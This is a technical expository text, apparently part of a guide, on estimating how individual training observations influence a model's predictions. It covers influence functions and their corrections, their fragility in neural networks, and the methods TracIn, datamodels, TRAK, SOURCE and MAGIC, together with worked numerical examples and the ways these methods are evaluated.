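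In one of their examples, the method found a problem that the model's coefficients didn't reveal. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had been readmitted. When the researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, the new model misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient on the prediction for a misclassified child.

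In another test, they changed 10% of the labels in a set of about 4,100 emails, some of them spam. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, which is how much removing an email from the training data would change the model's loss on that email. Reviewing emails in this order found the changed labels faster than starting with the highest-loss emails.

They also used a version of the formula to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right. Altering one training image, too slightly for a person to notice, flipped the prediction for 57% of them. Altering ten training images flipped all but one. They retrained only the network's last layer, on 1,800 images, and expected the attack to be harder with more data.

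### An estimate of 0.448 when the answer is 1.0

In the five-point regression from earlier, with x values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and y values of 1 to 5, removing the last point raises the slope from 0.4 to 1.0. The point's residual is −0.4, so with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient of its loss is 0.4 for the intercept and 4 for the slope. Multiplying the inverse of the Hessian, XᵀX, by this gradient gives an estimated slope increase of 0.048, from 0.4 to 0.448. The estimate has the right sign but is less than a tenth of the true change.

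The ranking is also wrong. The influence function estimates a change of −0.048 for the first point, the same magnitude as for the last, but the true changes are −0.08 for the first and 0.6 for the last.

The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian of all five points, although removing one also removes that point's contribution to the curvature. The spread of the x values constrains the slope. Their squared distances from the average add up to 50 with all five points but only 5 without the last, so removing that point leaves the slope much less constrained.

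Dividing the estimate of 0.048 by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage of 0.92, gives the exact value, 0.048/0.08 = 0.6. In linear regression, this is the deletion formula used to compute Cook's distance.

The estimate of 0.048 is correct for a different change to the data, moving the recorded value onto the model's prediction. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, proved that for common losses, including squared error and logistic loss, an observation's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to the recorded value times the observation's residual. The influence function therefore gives, to a first approximation, the effect of that move. Moving the last y from 5 to 5.4 raises the slope to 0.448, but the line also moves up, which leaves the point below it again. Repeating the move brings the point onto the line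 only when y reaches 10, where the slope is 1.0.

Because the residual is a factor in the score, an observation that the model fits perfectly has zero influence, however much the model depends on its label. A network may therefore give a negligible score to an observation whose wrong label it has memorised. Geertsema and Geertsema suggest using the sensitivity alone to estimate what would happen if a label were different. The California Housing dataset records every house value above a limit as the limit itself. They raised these capped values by 5% to 50%, refitted a network and compared the shifts in its predictions with those estimated from sensitivity and from influence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, sensitivity scored at least 0.98 and influence at most 0.27. They don't regard this as a fault in influence functions, which measure the effect of changing an observation's weight, not its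 label.

### Rescaled influence functions

The same correction works beyond least squares. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, replace the full Hessian with the Hessian of the remaining observations, H₋ᵢ:

rescaled influence = H₋ᵢ⁻¹ g

This is one Newton step towards the new optimum, which means treating the loss as a parabola and moving to its minimum. For logistic regression and similar models, the step equals H⁻¹g/(1 − h), where h is the leverage defined earlier for logistic regression, so it needs no second matrix inversion. Pregibon's 1981 one-step formula gives the same estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins sum these single-removal estimates to estimate the effect of removing a group.

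The correction is not always enough. The table compares the five-point regression with the earlier logistic regression on 22 borrowers, where the borrower at x = 10 had a wrong label.

| Observation removed | Slope with it | Influence function | Rescaled | Actual refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the five points | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borrower with the wrong label | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

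In logistic regression, the curvature depends on the parameters. At the old fit, the borrower at −10 supplies about 80% of the curvature that remains after the removal. As the slope rises, the prediction for that borrower approaches certainty and that borrower's contribution to the curvature almost disappears, so the slope keeps rising well past where one Newton step stops.

Estimating the query's loss with the chain rule adds another error. For a query at x = 8 with a recorded value of 8, the five-point line predicts 4.6, so the loss is 5.78. Removing the last point would bring the loss to zero, and the rescaled parameters give exactly this result. But the chain rule treats the loss as linear in the parameters, so using it with the rescaled change gives a loss of −5.78, which is impossible. When the estimated change is large, it is safer to compute the query's loss directly from the new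 parameters.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their method on logistic regressions. For every dataset except the email data, the features came from networks that others had already trained.

| Data set | Task | Observations | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DogFish | dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3,294 |
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 |
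| CatDog | cat or dog | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| AutoTruck | car or lorry | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 |

They removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, one group at a time, and refitted the model each time. On the first five data sets, the rescaled estimates were close to the true changes in almost every case, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. When all the leverages are similar, the ordinary estimates are all too small by about the same factor, so they still rank the groups correctly. On CatDog, however, they put some of the groups in the wrong order.

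The correction is larger when there are fewer observations per feature. On IMDB, with 78 reviews per feature, the two methods nearly agreed. As the researchers discarded reviews, the ordinary estimates got worse. The rescaled estimates stayed more accurate, though they were also inaccurate in the smallest samples. Strong regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, also made the two methods agree more closely, because the penalty adds curvature that removing observations doesn't reduce.

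In a further test, they added a wrongly labelled image to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. The rescaled estimates were again much closer to the actual effect. This matters for finding label errors because ordinary influence scores are least accurate for high-leverage observations.

The rescaled estimates for ESC-50 were visibly imperfect. All the tests used logistic regression, and the method needs the inverse of the Hessian, which is infeasible to compute for very large models. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the method to stop a determined attacker from planting bad data.

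### How large the error should be

Earlier guarantees for these estimates required the loss to be strongly curved everywhere, which is untrue even for logistic regression, where the curvature fades as the coefficients grow. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) replace this requirement with local conditions. For convex losses, whose local minima are all global, they prove that the estimate is close to the true refit if the loss is well curved near the end of the Newton step and the Hessian changes slowly along the step.

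They worked out the error for logistic regression with normally distributed features. For one observation removed from n, with d features, and ignoring logarithmic factors:

- the Newton step misses the refitted parameters by about d/n²
- the influence function differs from the Newton step by about d√d/n²

Removing a typical observation moves the parameters by about √d/n. The influence function's error is about d/n of that change, and d/n is the average leverage. This roughly matches linear regression, where the influence function misses a fraction of the effect equal to the observation's leverage h. The Newton step's relative error is smaller than the influence function's by a factor of √d.

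The proof assumes that n is much larger than d². Both errors are small for a typical observation in that range, and Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling outside it. When a large random group of k observations is removed, they recommend a second correction, multiplying by n/(n − k). *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), which studies models with many features, also starts from a leave-one-out formula that uses the Hessian computed without the removed observation.

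For linear and logistic regression there is little reason to use the uncorrected score, since the leverage costs almost nothing to compute.

### Why neural networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training found the single lowest point of the loss, which does not hold for neural networks. *Under the Influence* (2026), a recent evaluation of influence functions, makes the same assumption when it derives them from leave-one-out.

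A network usually has many sets of parameters that fit equally well. Suppose a model predicts (a + b)x, and the best value of a + b is 3. Then a = 1 and b = 2 fit as well as a = 2 and b = 1. Raising a while lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction and no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula, which uses this inverse, is therefore undefined for modern networks.

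The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. If the gradient in some direction is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.001, the formula gives a move of 10. Adding damping of 0.01 reduces the move to about 0.9. Damping makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on a constant the analyst chose, especially in directions with little curvature.

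Researchers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, often to avoid overfitting. The total gradient is then not zero, so the first equation of the derivation is false. Retraining without an observation may change the network mainly because of the extra training.

### Are influence functions fragile?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the measured effects of retraining for networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

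Larger networks on images gave mixed results. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss but only 0.09 for one with a median loss. Weight decay did not always help, and some networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. In the small network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images and much worse for lower-ranked ones.

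On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining itself was unreliable there. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. They noted that such a change can obscure the effect of removing one image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates were accurate but that researchers had compared them with the wrong thing. They divided the gap between the influence function and retraining from scratch into five parts:

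- **Warm start.** Retraining begins from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the trained ones.
- **Proximity.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** Retraining continues to fit the other observations.
- **Linearization.** The formula assumes a constant rate of change as the weight falls to zero.
- **Solver error.** The computer only approximates the inverse Hessian times the gradient.

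The first three parts were the largest in every neural network they tested. These are differences between two questions, and only the last two are errors in the calculation. To describe the question that the formula does answer, they defined the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and looks for new parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

- a penalty for changing the network's predictions on the training data
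- minus the loss on the removed observation, divided by n
- a penalty for moving the parameters

With squared error, the first penalty is the squared difference between the old and new predictions. In effect, the network unlearns one observation while keeping its other predictions, including the wrong ones, as they were. The trained network already minimises both penalties, so training does not need to have finished.

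The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of actual change in test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
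| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 randomly chosen training images per model, so chance could explain most of the numbers in the first two columns, but the third column is clearly different. Rank correlations in that column were lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet, so even for this question the order of the less influential images is uncertain.

Their argument does not account for the error in the five-point regression. That model has a single optimum, training is complete and there is no damping, so the first three parts of the error are zero. The proximal Bregman response is therefore the same as the effect of leaving the point out, and the formula misses 92% of that effect. All of that error comes from linearization, and a high-leverage observation can cause it in any model.

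The two papers agree that the influence function predicts the effect of retraining a neural network poorly, but they differ on whether that is a failure. The answer to the modified question is enough for someone who wants to know which observations the present network depends on, but a bank that plans to delete a record and retrain needs to know how the new model will behave.

Retraining once is not a reliable standard either. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, changing only the random starting parameters. They measured every training image's effect on each test image by leave-one-out retraining, then compared the results from different starting points. The average correlation between starting points was 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.02 for influence functions. The most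 influential 10% of training images under one starting point shared 19% of their members with the top 10% under another for leave-one-out retraining and 26% for influence functions, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

These networks were at least 95% accurate, so removing one image of 1,000 probably changed very little, and the correlations may be mostly noise. But such small effects are normal for a single observation in a large data set. No estimate can consistently match leave-one-out retraining if the retraining results vary from run to run. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several trained models, which made the scores much more stable. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues also re-examined the earlier experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). They found influence functions less fragile than reported and attributed part of the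 mismatch to randomness in retraining, according to a summary in *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024).

Researchers now largely accept both the criticism and the reply. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman version as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining. The older worry persists where errors can build up. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) used influence to reweight training data. With a small neural network, a method that scored the data once worked best, and the researchers suspect that repeated scoring compounds the errors.

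An influence score from a single neural network is not stable when the network is retrained. An observation that ranks near the top in several independently trained networks is a much better candidate for testing by removal.

### The same few observations explain everything

People also use influence scores to explain a prediction by listing the training observations that contributed most to it. These lists are often unhelpful because the same few odd observations appear for many predictions.

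The cause is the gradient g, which appears in the score for every query. As in the label-swap audit, its size is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. If p is 0.98 for a typical image and 0.05 for a mislabelled one, 1 − p is 0.02 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The mislabelled image's gradient is therefore roughly 48 times as large, so the image can outrank a typical one that is far more relevant to the query. The same happens to a lesser degree with ambiguous images. Researchers call such high-loss training observations class outliers, though their features may be ordinary.

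In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The 50,000 entries on these lists included only 4,869 different images, and the network gave those images' recorded labels an average probability of 0.51.

Their remedy is to divide each score by the observation's overall effect on the model. One version divides by the size of the estimated change in the parameters, and the other by the square root of the observation's self-influence:

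relative influence = (g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g) / √(gᵀ H⁻¹ g)

Suppose a mislabelled image has an influence of 0.30 on a query and a self-influence of 9, while a typical image has an influence of 0.10 and a self-influence of 0.04. Ordinary influence ranks the mislabelled image first, but relative influence ranks the typical image first, with 0.5 against 0.1. Relative influence no longer estimates the effect of removing an observation, unlike rescaled influence, which uses 1 − h to make that estimate more accurate.

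With relative influence, the CIFAR-10 lists contained about 26,500 different images, with an average probability of 0.92. The explanations also looked more sensible. For example, a model that predicts the language of a surname classified Vasyukov as Russian. Ordinary influence explained this with Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan, while relative influence gave names such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

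Barshan and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits. For each of 100 queries, they removed the top-ranked training image and retrained the model. Removing the image chosen by ordinary influence raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0086 for the one chosen by relative influence. The losses on the whole training set changed about 13 times less with relative influence. In this model, relative influence therefore chose images whose effect was more specific to the query and nearly as large.

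In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) argued that relative influence makes explanations less faithful to the model. They planted rules in a collection of text messages, for example by labelling all French messages as spam, and confirmed that the classifier had learned them. A faithful explanation for a French message should consist mostly of other French messages, including any that break the rule. Across their rules, 76% to 82% of the messages listed by ordinary influence met the rule's condition, depending on the length of the list, compared with 20% to 30% for relative influence.

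Relative influence gives a lower rank to observations with a high loss, which the messages that reveal a rule tend to have, especially the few that break it. The test covered only three artificial rules in one collection, but the gap is large. Relative influence did better on the other measures. In a classifier of dogs and fish, its examples were more similar to the query, and two explanations rarely included the same image.

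In *AIDE*, Nematov and colleagues propose keeping class outliers that resemble the query and dropping the rest. Their method also sorts influential observations by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches it. For a prediction that looks correct, it shows only supporting observations, whether or not their labels match the prediction. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four kinds so that the user can look for the source of the mistake.

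The right list depends on who will read it. A mislabelled record that also appears in a thousand other explanations does little to help a loan applicant understand why the bank refused them, but someone looking for faults in the data should start with it. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist may want to see both lists. Counting how often each training observation appears across many queries is a quick way to choose which labels to check first.

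## Estimating influence by following or repeating training

An influence function requires only the finished model, but it assumes that training reached a minimum. Other methods follow or repeat training. Some add up how much each observation changed the query's loss during training, others train many models on random subsets of the data and compare them, and others differentiate the final output through every training step. None of them requires training to have reached a minimum, though some take thousands of times as much computation as training one model.

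### Adding up the steps

Each time gradient descent uses a training observation, the parameters change, and so does the query's loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which scores an observation by the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used it. If every step uses a single observation, these scores add up across all observations to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

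Measuring them directly would mean choosing the query before training begins. TracIn estimates them from gradients instead:

fall in the query's loss ≈ learning rate × (query's gradient · observation's gradient)

The learning rate sets the step size, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is positive when a step that improves the fit to the training observation also improves the fit to the query.

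Suppose the model is a line a + bx, a and b start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error. The query has x = 2 and a recorded value of 3, so its loss starts at 4.5.

| Step | Observation used | Its gradient | Query's gradient | TracIn estimate | Actual fall in the query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, y = 2 | (−2, −2) | (−3, −6) | 0.1 × 18 = 1.80 | 1.62 |
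| 2 | x = −1, y = 1 | (−1, 1) | (−2.4, −4.8) | 0.1 × −2.4 = −0.24 | −0.245 |

Step 1 moves the line to 0.2 + 0.2x and lowers the query's loss. Step 2 halves the slope and raises the loss slightly. The estimates are slightly off because the query's gradient changes during a step, and smaller steps would reduce the error. In a network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes.

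Few people save the parameters after every step, so the practical version adds up the same products over a handful of saved checkpoints, as if training had used every observation once at each checkpoint. It needs one gradient per observation per checkpoint, but no retraining or inverse Hessian. The choice of checkpoints affects the ranking. In the digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabelled lorries there.

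TracIn and leave-one-out can disagree even when both are computed exactly. If the training data contain two copies of an image, removing one may change nothing, but both copies get a high TracIn score. An observation can also get a high TracIn score for an improvement early in training, even if later training steps would have made the same improvement without it.

### Training on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining for all 50,000 images in a data set, repeated often enough to average out the randomness, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used each run to help estimate the influence of every image. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, so about 2,800 networks trained on any given image and 1,200 did not. The image's influence on a query is the share of the first group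 that classify the query correctly, minus the share of the second group that do.

For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks. By their error bound, each estimate then has a standard error of at most about 0.05.

The query can also be the training image itself. Feldman and Zhang call an image's influence on itself memorisation. It is the chance that a network predicts the image's recorded label after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. If 97% of the networks trained on a photograph predict its recorded label and 12% of the others do, its memorisation is 0.85. For an ordinary photograph, the shares might be 99% and 97%, giving 0.02.

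About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, and more than a third of CIFAR-100's scored above 0.25. Removing those ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Why label errors and rare cases look alike

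High self-influence means that the model can learn an image's label only from that image, because the rest of the data would not lead it to the same label. A cat labelled "dog" has high self-influence because the other cat images would lead the model to predict "cat". The only photograph of a bee from below also has high self-influence, because nothing else in the data resembles it.

TracIn's version of self-influence has the same ambiguity. When an observation is its own query, each product is the squared length of its gradient, and the total is large for any observation the model was slow to learn.

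An image's effect on predictions for other images can help to separate the two cases. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of a correct prediction on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images, involving 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set). For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had this much influence.

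They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from its 1,015 pairs. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4% on the paired test images and from 76.1% to 73.5% overall. The paired test images account for nearly all of the overall drop, so memorising these training images mainly helped the model classify a few similar test images.

Some of that benefit comes from flaws in the data set. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of those showed visibly similar objects in unrelated photographs.

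A reviewer can therefore sort the training data by self-influence and check which test predictions each high-scoring observation improves. If it improves predictions for similar, correctly labelled cases, it is probably a valuable rare case. If it improves none, its label may be wrong or the test set may contain nothing like it, so someone still has to inspect the observation before deciding whether to remove it.

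Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the network's last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but found 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer removed almost none of its effect.

### Datamodels

Comparing averages treats each training image separately. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead fits one linear regression per query to the results of all the training runs. Each row of data describes one trained network. The features are 50,000 ones and zeros that show which training images the network had, and the outcome is its margin on the query, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A coefficient of 0.3 means that including that image raises the margin by an estimated 0.3. A penalty sets many coefficients to zero,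 since a prediction probably depends on relatively few images.

The main estimates for CIFAR-10 used 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Training one network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, or all 300,000 in about a week. The same networks can be used for every query. For new random halves, the regressions' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on those halves.

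Hardly anyone can train a large model 300,000 times, so datamodels mostly serve as a standard for cheaper methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built a grade on the same idea, the linear datamodeling score. For one query, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training data.
2. Train five models on each half and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each half, add up the scores that the method under test gives to the observations in it.
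4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs.

The final grade is the average over many queries. Suppose that, for one query, a method scores three observations A, B and C at 3, 1 and −2. The scores sum to 4 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and −1 for B and C. If models trained on those pairs have margins of 2.1, 1.7 and 0.4, the order matches and the grade is 1. If the first two margins were swapped, the grade would be 0.5.

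### TRAK

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, approximates the network with a logistic regression in which an observation's features are the entries of its gradient. The approximation relies on the network's output changing almost linearly with the parameters when they are close to their trained values. Pregibon's one-step formula for logistic regression can then estimate the effect of removing an observation.

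That regression would be enormous because it would have one feature per parameter. TRAK makes each gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. It averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. It also leaves out the division by 1 − h. This made little difference in Park and colleagues' tests, although the division accounted for most of the answer in the five-point regression.

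TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. It was about as fast as TracIn and predicted the outputs of retrained models much better.

Shortening the gradients too much can hide influential observations. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when each gradient is shortened from d entries to k. An influential observation's score on itself shrinks in proportion to k/d, but the bound on irrelevant observations' scores shrinks only in proportion to the square root of k/d. If the gradients have 10,000 times fewer entries, the influential score falls about 10,000-fold and the bound on the irrelevant scores only 100-fold.

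### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling, unlike TracIn, tracks how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one. Each later step multiplies a small shift in the parameters by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the factor is 0.9, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of the shift remains. With a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and 95% remains. An early observation can therefore have a lasting effect where the loss is nearly flat, but almost none where it is sharply curved. Adding up what remains from every use of an observation gives its effect on the final parameters.

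This calculation works even if training has not finished, and it can handle a model trained on one data set and then another. But it needs the parameters from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed earlier work and reported that the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

The SOURCE approximation divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Six saved checkpoints were enough for the experiments, and SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. In tests on models with up to 120 million parameters, it predicted the effect of removing groups of observations better than earlier methods did, especially for models trained in stages or stopped early.

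SOURCE can also guide the choice of damping in an influence function. With a single segment, its formula behaves much like an influence function with damping 1/(learning rate × number of steps), which is 0.1 for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It gives every training observation a weight of 1, as the influence function does, and works backwards from the query's loss through each training update to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. To save memory, it keeps only some checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them to recover the parameters in between. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced this way of computing the derivatives and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in imitation learning to estimate how each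 recorded demonstration affects the trained system's performance.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a network on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For the language model Gemma-2B, further trained to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

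The comparison puts the earlier methods at a greater disadvantage than is apparent. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting parameters and data order fixed, so the methods had to predict the result of one particular run, whereas TRAK estimates the average over many runs. MAGIC can estimate that average too, but only by repeating the whole calculation for several runs.

"Exact" also applies only to the derivative, which approximates the effect of removing an observation. If the five-point regression were fully trained, MAGIC would estimate the new slope as 0.448, as the influence function does, when the true value is 1.0. A random 1% of a large data set consists mostly of ordinary observations, so these tests provide little evidence of how well MAGIC handles a single high-leverage observation.

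The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have regular effects, but many standard procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary steps first usually fixes this, but MAGIC then cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

### Many queries at once

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a single query took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK took at least 20 times as long. But TRAK's running time barely grows with more queries, while 500 MAGIC queries would take about 125 hours.

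*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by combining queries. A backward pass can start from any weighted combination of queries, and it returns the same weighted combination of their influence scores. The method runs 50 such passes, each with an additional forward pass, then approximates each query's scores by the closest combination of the 50 results.

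The saving greatly reduces accuracy. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, the best version had a linear datamodeling score of 0.34, and 100 passes raised it to 0.45. Computing all 500 queries separately gave 0.91. For a small language model trained on children's stories, the three figures were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.995.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints | One gradient per observation per checkpoint |
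| Datamodels | Models trained on random subsets | 300,000 training runs for CIFAR-10 |
| TRAK | A few models trained on random subsets | Under a hundredth of the cost of datamodels |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints | About six times an influence function |
| MAGIC | A smooth training run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five training runs per query |
| Sketched metadifferentiation | The same as MAGIC | For example, 50 backward and 50 forward passes for 500 queries |

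MAGIC is the strongest choice for someone who has full control of the training code and needs to explain one important prediction. TRAK is more practical for thousands of predictions, and TracIn suits someone who has only the checkpoints and wants a list of labels to check.

### Grades that disagree

Researchers evaluate these methods mainly by their agreement with leave-one-out retraining, their linear datamodeling score, and how quickly they find deliberately changed labels. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

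Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's labels and ranked the images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's list contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with under half for influence functions. But TracIn did far worse than TRAK on Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score. The label test uses only self-influence, so a method that returned the same high-loss images for every query could do well on it without predicting anything about a particular query.

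The linear datamodeling score is based on sums over many observations, so a method can score highly while misplacing the most influential one. The score also uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of the predicted effect. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, TRAK's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled before they could be plotted alongside the true losses.

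Chen and colleagues' results include a clear reversal. The table compares ways of choosing 50 mixtures for 500 CIFAR-10 queries. The error is the distance from MAGIC's scores (0 is a perfect match), and the last column shows results for removing 1% of the training data.

| Choice of mixtures | Error in the influence scores | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, designed to reproduce the scores | 0.49 | 0.24 |
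| Principal components of the query gradients | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Random mixtures | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| SPELL, designed for the datamodeling score | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 50 of the queries, unmixed | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Principal components rank second by error but last by the datamodeling score, while SPELL ranks fourth by error but first by the datamodeling score. The error depends mostly on the queries with the largest influence scores, whereas the datamodeling score counts every query equally. For example, one query's scores might have a total size of 10 and another's a total size of 1. A method that reproduces the first query's scores perfectly and sets the second's to zero has an error of only 0.10, but gives no information about half of the queries.

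A test of an influence method is therefore useful only if it resembles the intended use. Someone cleaning labels should look for tests on labels that were changed, preferably in a realistic way, and someone planning to delete data should look for tests that retrain the model.

### How much the scores change between runs

Leave-one-out agreement is also a problem because leave-one-out retraining is itself unstable. Karthikeyan and Søgaard varied the starting parameters, the order of the training data and the number of observations per step. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores from two runs on their handwritten zeros and ones.

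| What differed between the runs | Leave-one-out | Influence function | TracIn from checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Order of the data | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Observations per step | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

TracIn was much more stable, but two runs with different starting parameters still agreed on only 56% of the most influential tenth of observations. The most stable methods, which included measuring the similarity between two observations' final gradients, did worst when Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the scores to find deliberately planted bad data, so stability alone is not evidence of accuracy. TracIn averaged over several models did best at this task.

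Feldman and Zhang's estimates average over thousands of networks and are more reproducible. Two separate sets of 2,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 gave 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other.

These results support treating influence as a distribution over training runs instead of a single number. Suppose one observation scores 0.30, 0.28, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.28 in five runs, and another scores 1.9, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2. Their averages are almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.32, but the first observation helps in every run, while the second's average is positive only because of one run. An analyst who saw only that run would rank the second observation far above the first.

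Expected influence, the average that Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend, avoids that mistake but still does not distinguish the two observations. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) go further by treating each score as a random variable, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026). Reporting the spread as well as the average takes no extra computation once the runs are finished.

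Tailor and colleagues instead score a group of training observations by how much more uncertain the prediction for the query would be without them. They calculate this using a simpler statistical model built from the network's gradients. An observation scores highly if it supplies information that the rest of the data lack, while a near-duplicate of one already in the group adds little to the group's score. The recorded labels affect the score only through the trained network, so a wrong label does not by itself raise it. This makes the method better suited to explaining a prediction than to finding label errors.

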